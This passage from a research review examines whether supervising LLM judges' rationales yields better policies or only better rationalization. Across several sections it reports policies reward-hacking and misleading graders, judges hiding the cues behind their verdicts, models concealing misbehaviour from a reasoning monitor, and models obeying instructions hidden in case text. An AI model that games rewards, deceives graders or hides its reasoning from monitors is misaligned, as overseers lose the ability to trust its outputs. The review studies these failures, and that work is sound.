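A judge's accuracy can also fail to predict policy quality for reasons unrelated to its rationales. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ranking accuracy counts all of a reward model's mistakes equally, although some are harmless to the policy and a few help it. Measures that account for each mistake's harm usually predict policy quality better, but the correlation can still be weak.

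### Two judges with the same accuracy

R-Align began with a training failure. Lai and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B, using RRM-32B as the judge for one and Qwen3-14B for the other. The judges' accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily under both, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the scores of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

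The meta-judge also rejected far more of RRM-32B's rationales. Lai and colleagues conclude that spurious correctness directly causes policies to decline. Comparing one pair of judges can't establish that, because these two also differ in size and training.

The comparison between R-Align and outcome training is better controlled. Each judge trained its own copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO, on prompts from a dataset of human chatbot comparisons. Another model, STEP3-VL-10B, wrote the reference answers. An answer much longer than its reference counted as a loss, so a policy couldn't win by padding.

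These are some of the policies' scores. AIME 2025 is a math competition, IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and WildBench and MultiChallenge test general conversation. The average covers eight benchmarks.

| Judge that trained the policy | Average | AIME 2025 | IFBench | WildBench | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 53.9 | 67.6 | 32.0 | 72.8 | 42.9 |
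| 8B, no further training | 58.1 | 64.8 | 35.0 | 79.4 | 52.8 |
| 8B, outcome reward | 57.6 | 58.3 | 30.3 | 84.3 | 55.0 |
| 8B, R-Align | 59.7 | 64.2 | 26.9 | 89.2 | 51.7 |
| 14B, no further training | 59.1 | 64.1 | 29.6 | 83.7 | 58.6 |
| 14B, outcome reward | 59.4 | 64.8 | 31.6 | 88.1 | 51.7 |
| 14B, R-Align | 61.7 | 67.2 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 55.7 |

Policies trained with R-Align's judges have the highest average at both sizes, about two points above policies trained with the outcome-trained judges. The 8B comparison is more informative because the two trained judges have almost the same accuracy on all three judging benchmarks and differ mainly in their rationales. If the gain is real, accuracy on those benchmarks doesn't explain it.

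The gains are less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract claims improvement in instruction following, but with the 8B judge, R-Align lowered the IFBench score from 30.3 to 26.9, the lowest of any policy. With the 14B judge, the score didn't change. The MultiChallenge score for the 8B judge was also higher after outcome training than after R-Align.

The 8B judge produced a slightly better policy before its outcome training than after it (average scores of 58.1 and 57.6), even though outcome training raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. It also raised the judge's fidelity score, the share of verdicts that are both right and accompanied by an accepted rationale, on two of the three benchmarks. But the half-point difference between the policies is small, and Lai and colleagues report only one policy for each judge, so we don't know how much the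 averages would vary between training runs.

### A correlation of 0.95

Lai and colleagues also correlated each judge's benchmark scores with the average score of the policy it trained. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.95 for the fidelity score and 0.37 for accuracy. They conclude that the fidelity score robustly predicts how well a judge will guide a policy.

The correlation covers seven judges, the six in the table above and RRM-32B. The paper's table of policies leaves out the one trained with RRM-32B, but assuming an average score of about 54.8 for that policy reproduces five of the six published correlations and gives 0.89 instead of 0.92 for the sixth. That score would be well below those of the other trained policies but about a point above the starting policy's, so the collapse may have been a drop from a higher score earlier in training.

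A single point that far from the rest can dominate a correlation. Here is what happens without it:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, seven judges | Fidelity, seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score still does better than accuracy on every benchmark, but accuracy no longer looks useless. Most of the contrast between them comes from the judge that prompted the research, which had ordinary accuracy and poor rationales and trained a bad policy.

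The other six judges aren't independent either, because they are two Qwen3 models in three versions each. Two of the six had R-Align training, which rewards what the fidelity score measures, and they trained the two best policies. So the correlation largely reflects how well R-Align's policies did. Without those two judges and RRM-32B, four remain, and on HelpSteer3 the correlation is 0.92 for accuracy and 0.42 for fidelity. Four judges are too few to prove anything, but the reversal shows how little data supports the original claim. Among those four, outcome training clearly worsened the 14B judge's rationales on all three benchmarks, but the policy it trained scored 0.3 points higher.

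Even with seven independent judges, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity and from −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a better design to study a related question, whether a judge's benchmark scores predict how well it ranks AI agents. It compares 30 judge variants with human ground truth and reports confidence intervals. The strongest predictor has a rank correlation of 0.90, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.92.

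A proper test of the fidelity score would need perhaps 20 or 30 judges built on different models by different developers, including some with equal accuracy but very different rationales. Researchers would train several policies with each judge to measure how much the results vary by chance. They would record their prediction before training any policies, and would have people or objective tests score the results.

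### RationaleRM's policies

Wang and colleagues used each of their two 30-billion-parameter judges to train a policy with GRPO for 90 steps. One judge had been trained on the outcome reward alone, the other on the product of outcome and agreement with human reasons. Both policies started from the same lightly fine-tuned model. They were tested on Arena-Hard v2, where a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. Scores are percentages, with the interval in brackets.

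| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6 (11.0–13.9) | 41.1 (38.8–43.3) |
| Outcome-only judge | 19.1 (17.5–20.9) | 62.0 (60.3–63.6) |
| RationaleRM's judge | 21.2 (19.6–23.4) | 69.1 (67.5–71.0) |

The intervals overlap on hard prompts, so that difference could easily be noise. The difference in creative writing is too large to be the kind of noise these intervals measure, but they don't cover variation between training runs, and there was only one policy per judge.

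Wang and colleagues suggest that creative requests often contain constraints, such as a word limit or a required element, which an outcome-only judge learns to skip. This fits the earlier finding that outcome training made the judge's reasons on creative writing less like people's. But RationaleRM's reward barely improved those reasons over the untrained model's, so the policy's gain may come from avoiding the damage from outcome training. Training a third policy with the untrained model as judge would have tested this.

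RationaleRM's judge was also more accurate than the judge it was compared with on both judging benchmarks. Better rationales are supposed to help by making a judge more accurate, but this difference in accuracy means the experiment can't show that we learn anything from a judge's rationales that we couldn't learn from its accuracy.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar gain for another judge with supervised reasoning. The policy trained on preferences from the judge's 8B version had the highest average win rate on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which both use language models as graders. Its advantage on AlpacaEval remained after a correction for length.

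### Policies that did better without the reasons

Zhang and colleagues tested whether judges do better when they write their reasons before their verdicts, as they should if good reasons improve verdicts. The judges scored answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria. The researchers trained two small policies with GRPO on the verdicts and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results. Judges that gave the verdict before the critique trained the best policy, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons.

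Most of this comes from the weaker of the two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Writing the verdict first was best in all eight comparisons with Qwen, but in only four of eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge writes inaccurate rationales and then follows them. If so, making the verdict depend causally on the rationale would harm the policy, because the rationale's mistakes would carry over into the verdict. These judges were not trained on their rationales, so the result is not evidence against R-Align, which tries to fix those mistakes.

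In the same experiments, replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 improved the policy in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, even though the ratings were less accurate and less consistent with their critiques. The ratings produced fewer ties, so GRPO could learn from more of the answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that reason with judges that only output a letter. They trained both kinds to predict which of two stories a larger "gold" judge preferred, then used them to train policies for creative writing. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the letter-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. In one of those seven, it peaked at 961 on a chess-style rating scale, while the policy trained with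 the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501.

The reasoning judges learned from an outcome reward, which does not supervise their rationales, while the letter-only judges learned by imitating the gold judge's verdicts. The gold judge also outputs only a letter, so it might share more tendencies with the letter-only judges than with the reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues note that the ranking depends on their choice of gold judge, and a smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

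### When the judge learns the gold judge's reasoning

The most thorough study of reasoning judges in policy training is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and Yale. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge to score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict these scores. Some of the smaller judges gave only a score, while others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained on the scores with reinforcement learning.

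The small judges were then used to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's final scores for its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
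| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, outcome reward only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, outcome reward only | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

All the policies eventually got near-maximum scores from the judges that trained them. The policies trained with non-reasoning judges did so by reward hacking, since their scores from the gold judge fell while their training reward rose. Bigger judges delayed this fall but didn't prevent it.

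The 4B judges come closest to repeating R-Align's motivating pair. Their agreement with the gold judge differs by less than a point, but only the one that had learned from the gold judge's reasons produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. The low scores for judges trained on outcomes alone also fit the results of Raychev and colleagues, whose reasoning judges were trained the same way. So far, the study seems to strongly support supervising rationales.

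The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from the Llama-3.1-8B policy and found that it consistently got high scores by misleading the gold judge about the answers' quality instead of doing what the user asked. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target the problem, but it still gave high scores.

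So learning the gold judge's reasoning led to policies that the gold judge scored highly, but that weren't necessarily better. One explanation is that the small judges learned the gold judge's consistent mistakes along with its reasoning, so responses that they wrongly scored highly also got high scores from the gold judge. The experiments don't test this directly. If this explanation is right, it applies to reference agreement in general. R-Align's judges learn to give the reasons that Gemini 3 Pro would give, including any bad ones.

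### Who grades the policy?

A different grader might have caught the problem. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the Llama policy on Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of another model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%). A policy trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers scored 90.8%, and also reached 86.2% on the hard prompts. It too had learned to mislead the grader. The grader, the prompts and the form of the judgment had all changed, and the high scores carried over anyway. (The policies built on two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark.)

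RationaleRM's only evidence about policies comes from this benchmark, and its clear gain is on the creative-writing part. That gain doesn't show that its policy learned to mislead graders. The policy trained for only 90 steps, stopping long before the jump that Liu and colleagues saw, and its 69% is far below their policy's 90%. But the score alone can't rule out that it did, and such a short run is weak evidence about whether better rationales would protect a policy that trains for longer.

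R-Align's evidence is broader. Five of its eight benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and language models grade the other three, including Arena-Hard v2. Averaging the two groups separately gives this:

| Judge that trained the policy | Five checkable benchmarks | Three model-graded benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, no further training | 57.2 | 59.6 |
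| 8B, outcome reward | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, no further training | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, outcome reward | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 |

The trained policies improve on the starting policy only on benchmarks graded by language models. On benchmarks with checkable answers, every trained policy does worse than the starting policy. Lai and colleagues attribute this decline to a familiar trade-off, in which training on human preferences makes a model somewhat worse at math and code. That's plausible, since the training prompts were ordinary chat requests and the starting policy was already good at math. But a policy that had partly learned to please graders would produce the same pattern.

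The best evidence for R-Align is in the first column, where persuasiveness earns no credit. Policies trained with R-Align judges lost less than those trained with outcome-trained judges, 1.7 points less with the 8B judge and 1.2 points less with the 14B judge. But the policy trained with the 8B judge that had no further training lost the least.

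## Does rewarding consistency produce faithful reasoning or better rationalization?

Several of the rewards described so far made judges' rationales fit their verdicts better. A judge could achieve this by basing its verdicts on the reasons it gives, or by deciding as before and writing better justifications. There is a simple argument that these rewards can't distinguish between the two. Whether it holds depends on the training data, and a small calculation shows how.

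### Why both can earn the same reward

RationaleRM, R-Align and DECERT all calculate the reward from text. They use the prompt, the two answers, the rationale, the verdict and the human label, and sometimes a list of reference reasons. These inputs don't include how the judge reached its verdict.

Suppose one judge compares two answers and picks the more accurate one. Another picks the answer with bullet points, then looks for the best true things to say in its favor. If answer A has bullet points and is also more accurate, both judges can write the same rationale: "Answer B gets the date wrong, so A is better."

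Because the same text gets the same reward, the reward on pairs like this can't favor a judge that weighs the evidence over one that rationalizes, however good the grader is. Whether the judge learns to weigh the evidence or to rationalize depends on the other training pairs and on which is easier to learn.

The main doubt is that a judge could learn to write good reasons without basing its verdicts on them. In the RationaleRM ablation that rewarded only the reasons, the verdicts began to contradict the reasons, which suggests that this does happen.

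*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* makes a more general version of the argument. A reward compresses many qualities into one number, so different behaviors can get the same score, and the survey predicts that training will drift toward whichever is easiest to produce. Its example is a flawed grader that gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. A better grader could tell those proofs apart because their texts differ, but it could not separate identical rationales.

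It's less clear that rationalizing takes a judge much less work than reasoning faithfully. Noticing bullet points is easier than checking dates, but a judge that picks an answer for its bullet points and then cites a wrong date in the other answer still has to find that date. Rationalizing mainly saves the work of looking for faults in the answer the judge already prefers.

### When rationalizing stops paying

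The natural reply is that the two judges differ when the cue and the evidence point to different answers. Suppose the answer with bullet points has the wrong date. A judge that still prefers it has to overlook the error, invent a fault in the better answer, or exaggerate a trivial one. Its verdict also doesn't match the label, so it earns nothing from a reward that requires a correct verdict.

Suppose an honest judge earns an average reward of 0.80, because it sometimes picks the wrong answer or gives a rationale that the grader rejects. A rationalizer always follows the cue. When the cue agrees with the evidence, the rationalizer earns 0.85, more than the honest judge, because it always picks the right answer on those pairs. When the cue and the evidence disagree, it earns 0. If $p$ is the share of pairs on which they agree, the rationalizer's average reward is $0.85p$.

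| Cue agrees with the evidence | Honest judge | Rationalizer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 90% of pairs | 0.80 | 0.765 |
| 95% of pairs | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The break-even point is 0.80/0.85, or about 94%. Below it, training favors the honest judge, and above it, the rationalizer.

The rationale reward does help in this example. Suppose the honest judge's verdicts are right 85% of the time and the cue agrees with the correct verdict 90% of the time. With an outcome reward alone, the honest judge would earn 0.85, while the rationalizer would earn 0.90 by following the cue. Requiring an acceptable rationale reverses the order, because even a judge that picks the right answer sometimes fails to make a good case for it.

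Unfortunately, a judge can also mix the two strategies, following the cue unless the answer it favors contains an obvious error. If the judge catches the error in 60% of the conflicting pairs and earns 0.80 on those, then at 90% agreement it earns 0.765 + 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.813, which is more than the honest judge earns. Its rationales on the conflicting pairs look excellent, but on most pairs the cue still determines the verdict and the rationale doesn't mention it. For the honest judge to earn more, conflicts would have to make up more than about 13.5% of the data, or the errors would have to be harder to spot.

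Bad labels also help the rationalizer. Suppose the agreement is still 90%, but the annotators fell for the cue in 30% of the conflicting pairs, which is 3% of the whole dataset. The honest judge earns nothing on those pairs, and its average drops to 0.776. If the grader accepts half of the rationalizer's arguments there, the rationalizer's average rises to 0.780 and it overtakes the honest judge.

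### What the training data must contain

So the data must include pairs in which each cue points away from the better answer, with labels that follow the evidence. There must be enough of these pairs to outweigh rationalizing's small advantage elsewhere, and some of the errors must be subtle.

Developers can get conflicting pairs for answer order just by showing each pair in both orders. In the example, this would limit a judge that rationalizes whichever answer comes first to about 0.43. For length or style, developers have to write or find the conflicting pairs, as Park and colleagues did for OffsetBias. They can at least check how serious the problem is by counting how often the longer or more heavily formatted answer wins in their preference data.

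The honest judge must also be accurate enough to earn more reward than one that follows a cue. If the comparisons are so difficult that weighing the evidence earns a reward of only 0.40, the break-even point falls to 0.40/0.85, or 47%, and following a cue can earn more reward even when the cue is wrong slightly more often than right.

### A consistency reward that favored shortcuts

A similar problem arose in an experiment with models that answer questions about images. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about counting and spatial relations. They first rewarded the model for correct answers and for formatting its reasoning and answer correctly.

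Accuracy rose during training, but the written reasoning generally agreed with the final answer less often. The paper calls this a loss of faithfulness, which it explicitly defines as only the agreement between the reasoning and the answer, as checked by another language model. A model that looked at the picture, decided on an answer, and then wrote a justification to match would pass this check.

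The researchers also added four kinds of text to the training questions, each in 10% of cases: a correct caption, a misleading caption, a correct start to the reasoning, and a misleading start. This made the model much better at resisting misleading captions, but its reasoning still grew less consistent with its answers.

They then gave credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it. This helped keep the answer and the reasoning in agreement. Combined with the planted text, however, it led the model to follow helpful captions and helpful starts instead of learning to tell them from misleading ones, because questions with helpful text offered an easy way to be both correct and consistent.

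One likely reason is that the new reward gave no credit for silent corrections. Suppose the planted reasoning describes a car as facing left, but the model identifies it as facing right. Under the original reward, the model could answer "right" without mentioning the error and get full credit. Under the new one, it also has to write that the planted reasoning was wrong. If it rarely does so, it gets little reward on questions with misleading planted reasoning and learns mostly from those with helpful reasoning.

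True and false additions were equally common, so a model that always followed them could be right only about half the time. This strategy should do worse than looking at the picture if the model interprets images well enough. Zhao and colleagues similarly conclude that such rewards can't secure both robustness and agreement unless the base model can already distinguish valid signals from invalid ones. The same condition applied in the worked example, where the honest method had to earn enough reward for training to favor it.

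Robustness and agreement may not have to conflict. Among the open models that other developers had trained from the same base, those that best resisted planted text also most often gave verdicts that contradicted their own reasoning. But closed models from OpenAI and Google did better on both. Nobody outside those companies knows exactly how these models were trained, and model size may explain part of the difference. Results from the paper's own training also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between datasets.

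### Training on one measure and testing on the others

If rewarding consistency made reasoning more faithful in general, training on one measure of faithfulness should improve the others too. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this most directly, with a framework called FaithMATE. The experiments used three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about science (OpenBookQA) and logic (LogiQA). Nobody has run the same experiment on judges.

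For each question, a model wrote 40 chains of reasoning. FaithMATE scored each chain on a single measure of faithfulness and kept the best and the worst. The researchers then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or, with DPO, to prefer it to the worst one. Five of the measures served as training targets:

- **Cut short:** remove the last third of the reasoning.
- **Planted mistake:** change a word to its opposite and let the reasoning continue from there.
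- **Filler:** replace the reasoning with dots.
- **Paraphrase:** reword the first part without changing its meaning.
- **Unlearning:** train the model to forget what one step says, then see whether its answer changes. The score is the share of steps for which it does.

The first three measures give a higher score when the disturbance lowers the probability of the original answer. Paraphrasing should not change the answer, so in that case a stable probability counts as faithful. A sixth measure, used only for testing, compares the parts of the question that influenced the reasoning with those that influenced the answer.

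The table shows the average change in each score on OpenBookQA, multiplied by 100. Rows are training targets, and columns are the measures used for testing.

| Trained on | Cut short | Planted mistake | Filler | Paraphrase | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 2.9 | −0.4 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 3.3 |
| Planted mistake | 2.3 | 3.6 | 1.3 | −1.9 | 1.0 |
| Filler | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 4.0 |
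| Paraphrase | 2.3 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Unlearning | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | −1.9 | 4.8 |

Most of the gains carried over, and on LogiQA every average was positive. But the changes are small for scores that can range from −1 to 1 (or from 0 to 1 for unlearning). Among the four measures that disturb the written reasoning, training on one improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons, which is more than the 72 expected by chance but not enough for a developer to rely on.

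The paraphrase column is the most worrying, because training on planted mistakes lowered this score in all six OpenBookQA runs. Sun and colleagues suggest that the measures conflict because most of them reward sensitivity to changes in the text, while the paraphrase measure rewards stability. A model that became more sensitive to any change in its reasoning would do better on most of the measures and worse on paraphrasing.

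Their attempt to combine the gains fits this explanation. They added the weight changes from pairs of separately trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The best combination raised the cut-short score from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38, far more than either version had gained alone. But all six combinations did worse on paraphrasing than the original model. *Why2Speak*, whose dependence bonus brought no measurable gain, also had difficulty separating sensitivity to the content from sensitivity to whether the text was there at all.

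The paper recommends unlearning as the most reliable training target because training on it improves text-based measures more consistently than training on text-based measures improves unlearning. The counts barely support that comparison. Training on unlearning improved text-based measures in 47 of 55 cases (85%), and training on text-based measures improved unlearning in 40 of 48 (83%). The first count also excludes a poor run of Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, which the second includes. Including it lowers the first figure to 48 of 60 (80%). Unlearning still transfers somewhat better across all the other measures, where the comparable figure for text-based targets is 74%.

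### What the higher scores rewarded

To find out what had changed, the researchers read the Qwen2.5-7B chains, from 27 questions, whose scores had risen most on the four text-based measures. They describe three mechanisms behind the gains.

The most common change was better agreement between the reasoning and the answer. This accounts for many of the 15 cases that improved on several measures at once, although four of those 15 answers were wrong. One question was which wheel would stop a car quicker. Before training, the model's reasoning was that dry brake pads give the most friction, but it chose the option with *wet* pads. After training, it still chose the wet pads, but its reasoning was that they increase friction "because water acts as a bonding agent". The cut-short score for this question rose from 0.19 to 0.92.

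This is close to what the pessimists predict. Before training, a reader could see that something was wrong because the reasoning contradicted the answer. After training, the model gave the same wrong answer with a false reason that supported it. The higher score indicates that the answer depends more on the last third of the text. But that part also states that the reasoning favors option A, so the model might be relying on this stated conclusion rather than on the claim about water.

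A second mechanism is a reduction in *post hoc* rationalization. In one example, before training, the model explained that fur color is inherited and only then discussed the options, one of which was that kittens look like their parents. After training, it discussed the options first and committed to an answer later, and the score rose from 0.00 to 0.96.

A higher score on this test probably doesn't show that the judge rationalizes less. The order in which a judge presents its points doesn't reveal when it settled on a verdict. Because the test removes the last third of the reasoning, a judge can raise its score just by saving the decisive point for the end. A judge trained this way might learn to write as though it were still undecided.

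The third mechanism is condensation. In eight cases that improved only on the planted-mistake measure, training removed redundant explanation and cut the average length from 899 characters to 730. All eight answers were correct before and after training. With less repetition, a single mistake has more effect, so the score rises even if the model reasons exactly as it did before.

The main text attributes gains specific to one measure mostly to less post hoc rationalization, but the paper's own count doesn't support this. Only two of the 12 such cases are labeled that way. Eight are the condensed ones, and the other two involve small changes in wording.

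Reading the chains explained the gains from unlearning less well. Some of those chains referred more explicitly to the fact supplied with the question, and others hardly changed. Unlearning also looks impractical for training judges. It takes about 20 minutes per chain on an A100, a data-center GPU, so scoring eight judgments for each of 8,000 comparisons would take about 21,000 GPU-hours. There may also be little to unlearn, because a judge's reasons mostly concern the two answers it is comparing, and a reason like "Answer B gets the date wrong" isn't a fact stored in its weights.

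### Can more tests close the gap?

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should optimize models for self-consistency because examining one output at a time misses failures like these. They propose scoring how a model behaves across related inputs. For written reasoning, they would change whatever was described as decisive and check whether the model's new behavior matches what the reasoning implied.

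Applied to a judge, this removes a premise of the argument for rationalization, since the reward no longer depends on a single text. Let $q'$ be the pair of answers after someone has corrected the fault that the rationale cited, and let $v'$ be the judge's verdict on it. Their consistency function becomes

$$\phi(q,r,v,q',v')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } v' \text{ is what } r \text{ implies for } q'\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

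The judge that prefers bullet points picks answer A but cites the wrong date in answer B as its reason. If B is otherwise the better answer, the rationale implies that B should win once the date is corrected. The judge still picks A, so it gets −1. An ordinary rationale reward would have missed this because the bullet points and the wrong date both favored A in the original pair. Editing the answers creates a conflict between the formatting cue and the evidence, which the training data lacked.

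The rationalizer can still pass by finding another fault in B, as it could in DECERT's edited-evidence test. The reward can't just require the verdict to change, because an honest judge would still prefer A if B had a second serious fault. The editor could instead correct every fault that the rationale cites and repeat the test. An answer has a limited number of real faults, so the rationalizer would eventually have to invent one or change its verdict. The reward would also have to require specific reasons, because a vague rationale such as "A is better overall" doesn't imply how any particular edit should affect the verdict.

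Pres and colleagues similarly expect deception to become harder to sustain as the tests cover more inputs. They concede that consistent behavior and explanations don't guarantee honesty. They also warn that plausible explanations easily persuade the people grading them, and they cite work in which consistency training made some experimental models more sycophantic. One objection is that they have only moved the difficulty into specifying what counts as consistent. They reply that comparing two responses is easier than writing a good one. For judges, that seems right when the change is a corrected date, but much less so when it is a warmer tone.

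*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* is more pessimistic, treating unfaithfulness as different in kind from problems like a preference for long responses, which developers can reduce by refining the reward. A reward model evaluates only text, so optimizing its score may only make the reasoning look better. The review argues that unfaithfulness is "fundamentally hard" to solve through reward design alone because every existing measure of faithfulness is a behavioral proxy.

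In support of this, the review finds that how much reasoning influences the answer and how faithful it is vary separately, so a single score can't capture both. Prompt examples, fine-tuning, and edits to the model's internal activations improved faithfulness only marginally, and the gains didn't carry over between benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on outcomes helped at first, but the gains leveled off. The review also cites evidence that reward models that score the whole text give unfaithful reasoning higher scores than faithful reasoning. This is an argument for rewarding outcomes over rationales, because outcome rewards at least don't reward a rationale for sounding convincing.

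The two positions overlap. The review's proposed remedies include behavioral tests that probe the underlying process, which is roughly what Pres and colleagues want to optimize. It also suggests rewards that draw on a model's internal states. The positions differ mainly on how much passing many behavioral tests would prove.

Because every measure of faithfulness is a proxy, no score can certify that a rationale is faithful. Training on a proxy could still make rationales more faithful, and the review's literature search ended in April 2025, before some of the better results. Hase and Potts's later work with simulators is reasonable evidence that training can get a model to report specific, removable cues. Their method helped much less with general changes to the question, so the review's pessimism fits the results better so far for the features of an answer that a judge is supposed to weigh.

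### When the visible signs fade

Rewarding consistency could make a judge's unfaithful rationales harder to detect without making them more faithful. In 2025, OpenAI reported that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning could keep misbehaving while showing fewer signs of it in that reasoning.

A rationale reward can put similar pressure on a judge, since it tends to penalize rationales that state a preference for bullet points. Training can often remove the statement more easily than the preference itself, because only the wording of the rationale has to change.

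The comparison is limited because a rationale reward requires the judge to name a real difference between the answers, and looking for one may turn up evidence that changes its verdict. A monitor that only penalizes suspicious remarks gives a model no such reason to look. A judge's rationale is also written from the start to justify a verdict to a reader, so it may never have been as candid as reasoning that a model writes only to work out an answer.

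The most important difference is whether the bad behavior earns reward. A model that exploits a flaw in its task keeps earning the task's reward for as long as the monitor misses it, but a judge that follows a cue loses reward whenever the cue contradicts the label, so training on enough conflicting pairs can remove the habit. That protection is mostly gone if the cue usually matches the label, as when bullet points go with the label 95% of the time. Following the cue then earns reward and admitting it lowers reward, so the judge learns to use the cue without saying so.

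## Can an auditor still tell the difference after training?

Once a judge has trained on a score, that score stops being independent evidence of how the judge uses its reasons. The same problem arises more slowly if a team trains ten judges and keeps the one with the best audit result. A useful audit needs tests that the team didn't use to train or choose the judge.

### Which tests can an auditor hold back?

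Using new data doesn't by itself make a test independent of training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) trains a model on how its explanations respond to altered inputs, and reports gains on datasets kept out of training. But the measure used on those datasets is closely related to the training signal, so the gains are stronger evidence that the training works on new questions than that it works on new kinds of unfaithfulness.

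Some tests also improve together. In the FaithMATE experiments, Sun and colleagues trained models on one measure of faithfulness at a time. Scores on the cut-short and filler tests each rose in 28 of the 36 cases where training targeted another text-based measure, but the paraphrase score rose in only 19 of 36. If a judge's reward had involved cutting its rationale short, an auditor who had kept the filler test out of training would probably see a gain on it whatever the judge had learned, so the paraphrase test would be more informative.

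There is better evidence that some training generalizes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* tested models on math problems with wrong hints, which were absent from their training. Models followed the hints about equally often with or without the modified training, but the modified training kept the hints' influence visible in the written reasoning.

These are the main tests that an auditor could keep for after training:

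| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vary a cue absent from training | An influence that the rationale leaves out | Cues that nobody thought to vary |
| Correct the fault that the rationale cites | A verdict that doesn't follow from the stated reason | A judge that notices the fault but ignores its own rationale |
| Replace the rationale | Whether the verdict depends on the rationale's content | What led the judge to write it |
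| Force a wrong verdict | Readiness to justify it | Whether the judge rationalizes in ordinary use |
| Swap internal activations | Influences that leave no trace in the text | What the swapped activations mean |

To test *JPO* (2026), a method for predicting criminal judgments, legal experts edited the evidence in 500 cases, changing one decisive fact in each, such as the grade of an injury or the quantity of a drug. The model's judgment changed as the law requires in 83% of cases, compared with 61% after ordinary fine-tuning and 43% before any fine-tuning. The test doesn't show whether the written reasons affected the judgment, because a model could take the injury grade straight from the case.

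*JPO* also reports that the model did worse on this test when the teacher that wrote its training rationales could argue backward from the known judgment. This is a concern for R-Align because Gemini was told only which answer had won when it wrote many of R-Align's reference rationales.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) changed a model's stated reason by replacing the statute or precedent it had named with an unrelated one, and left the evidence unchanged. They then read the model's developing verdict from its internal states. They conclude that naming an authority is a poor guide to whether the verdict depends on it. Five models followed an instruction hidden in the facts of the case 73% to 96% of the time, far more often than they changed their verdict when the authority was replaced.

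### Forcing a verdict and corrupting its justification

Another way to test a judge's reasons is to fix either the verdict or the reasons and let the model write the other. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, did both with LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model. Such a model starts with blanks and can fill them in any order rather than left to right, so it can write reasons around a verdict that is already there. The task was to judge a claim true or false given some evidence and justify the verdict in about 48 tokens.

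Devasier inserted the wrong verdict and let the model fill in the justification. A second model sorted the results. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the right answer. In 37% it reached the wrong verdict through a logical error, and in 13% it invented facts. (The abstract puts rationalization at 56%, but that includes 6% that the second model classed as "other".)

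In the reverse test, LLaDA was given the corrupted justifications, with telltale words such as "true" and "supported" masked, and filled in only the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when it read justifications written by people. In one case, the corrupted justification gave September 2020 as the date the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett, a date found nowhere in the evidence, and the model called a true claim false.

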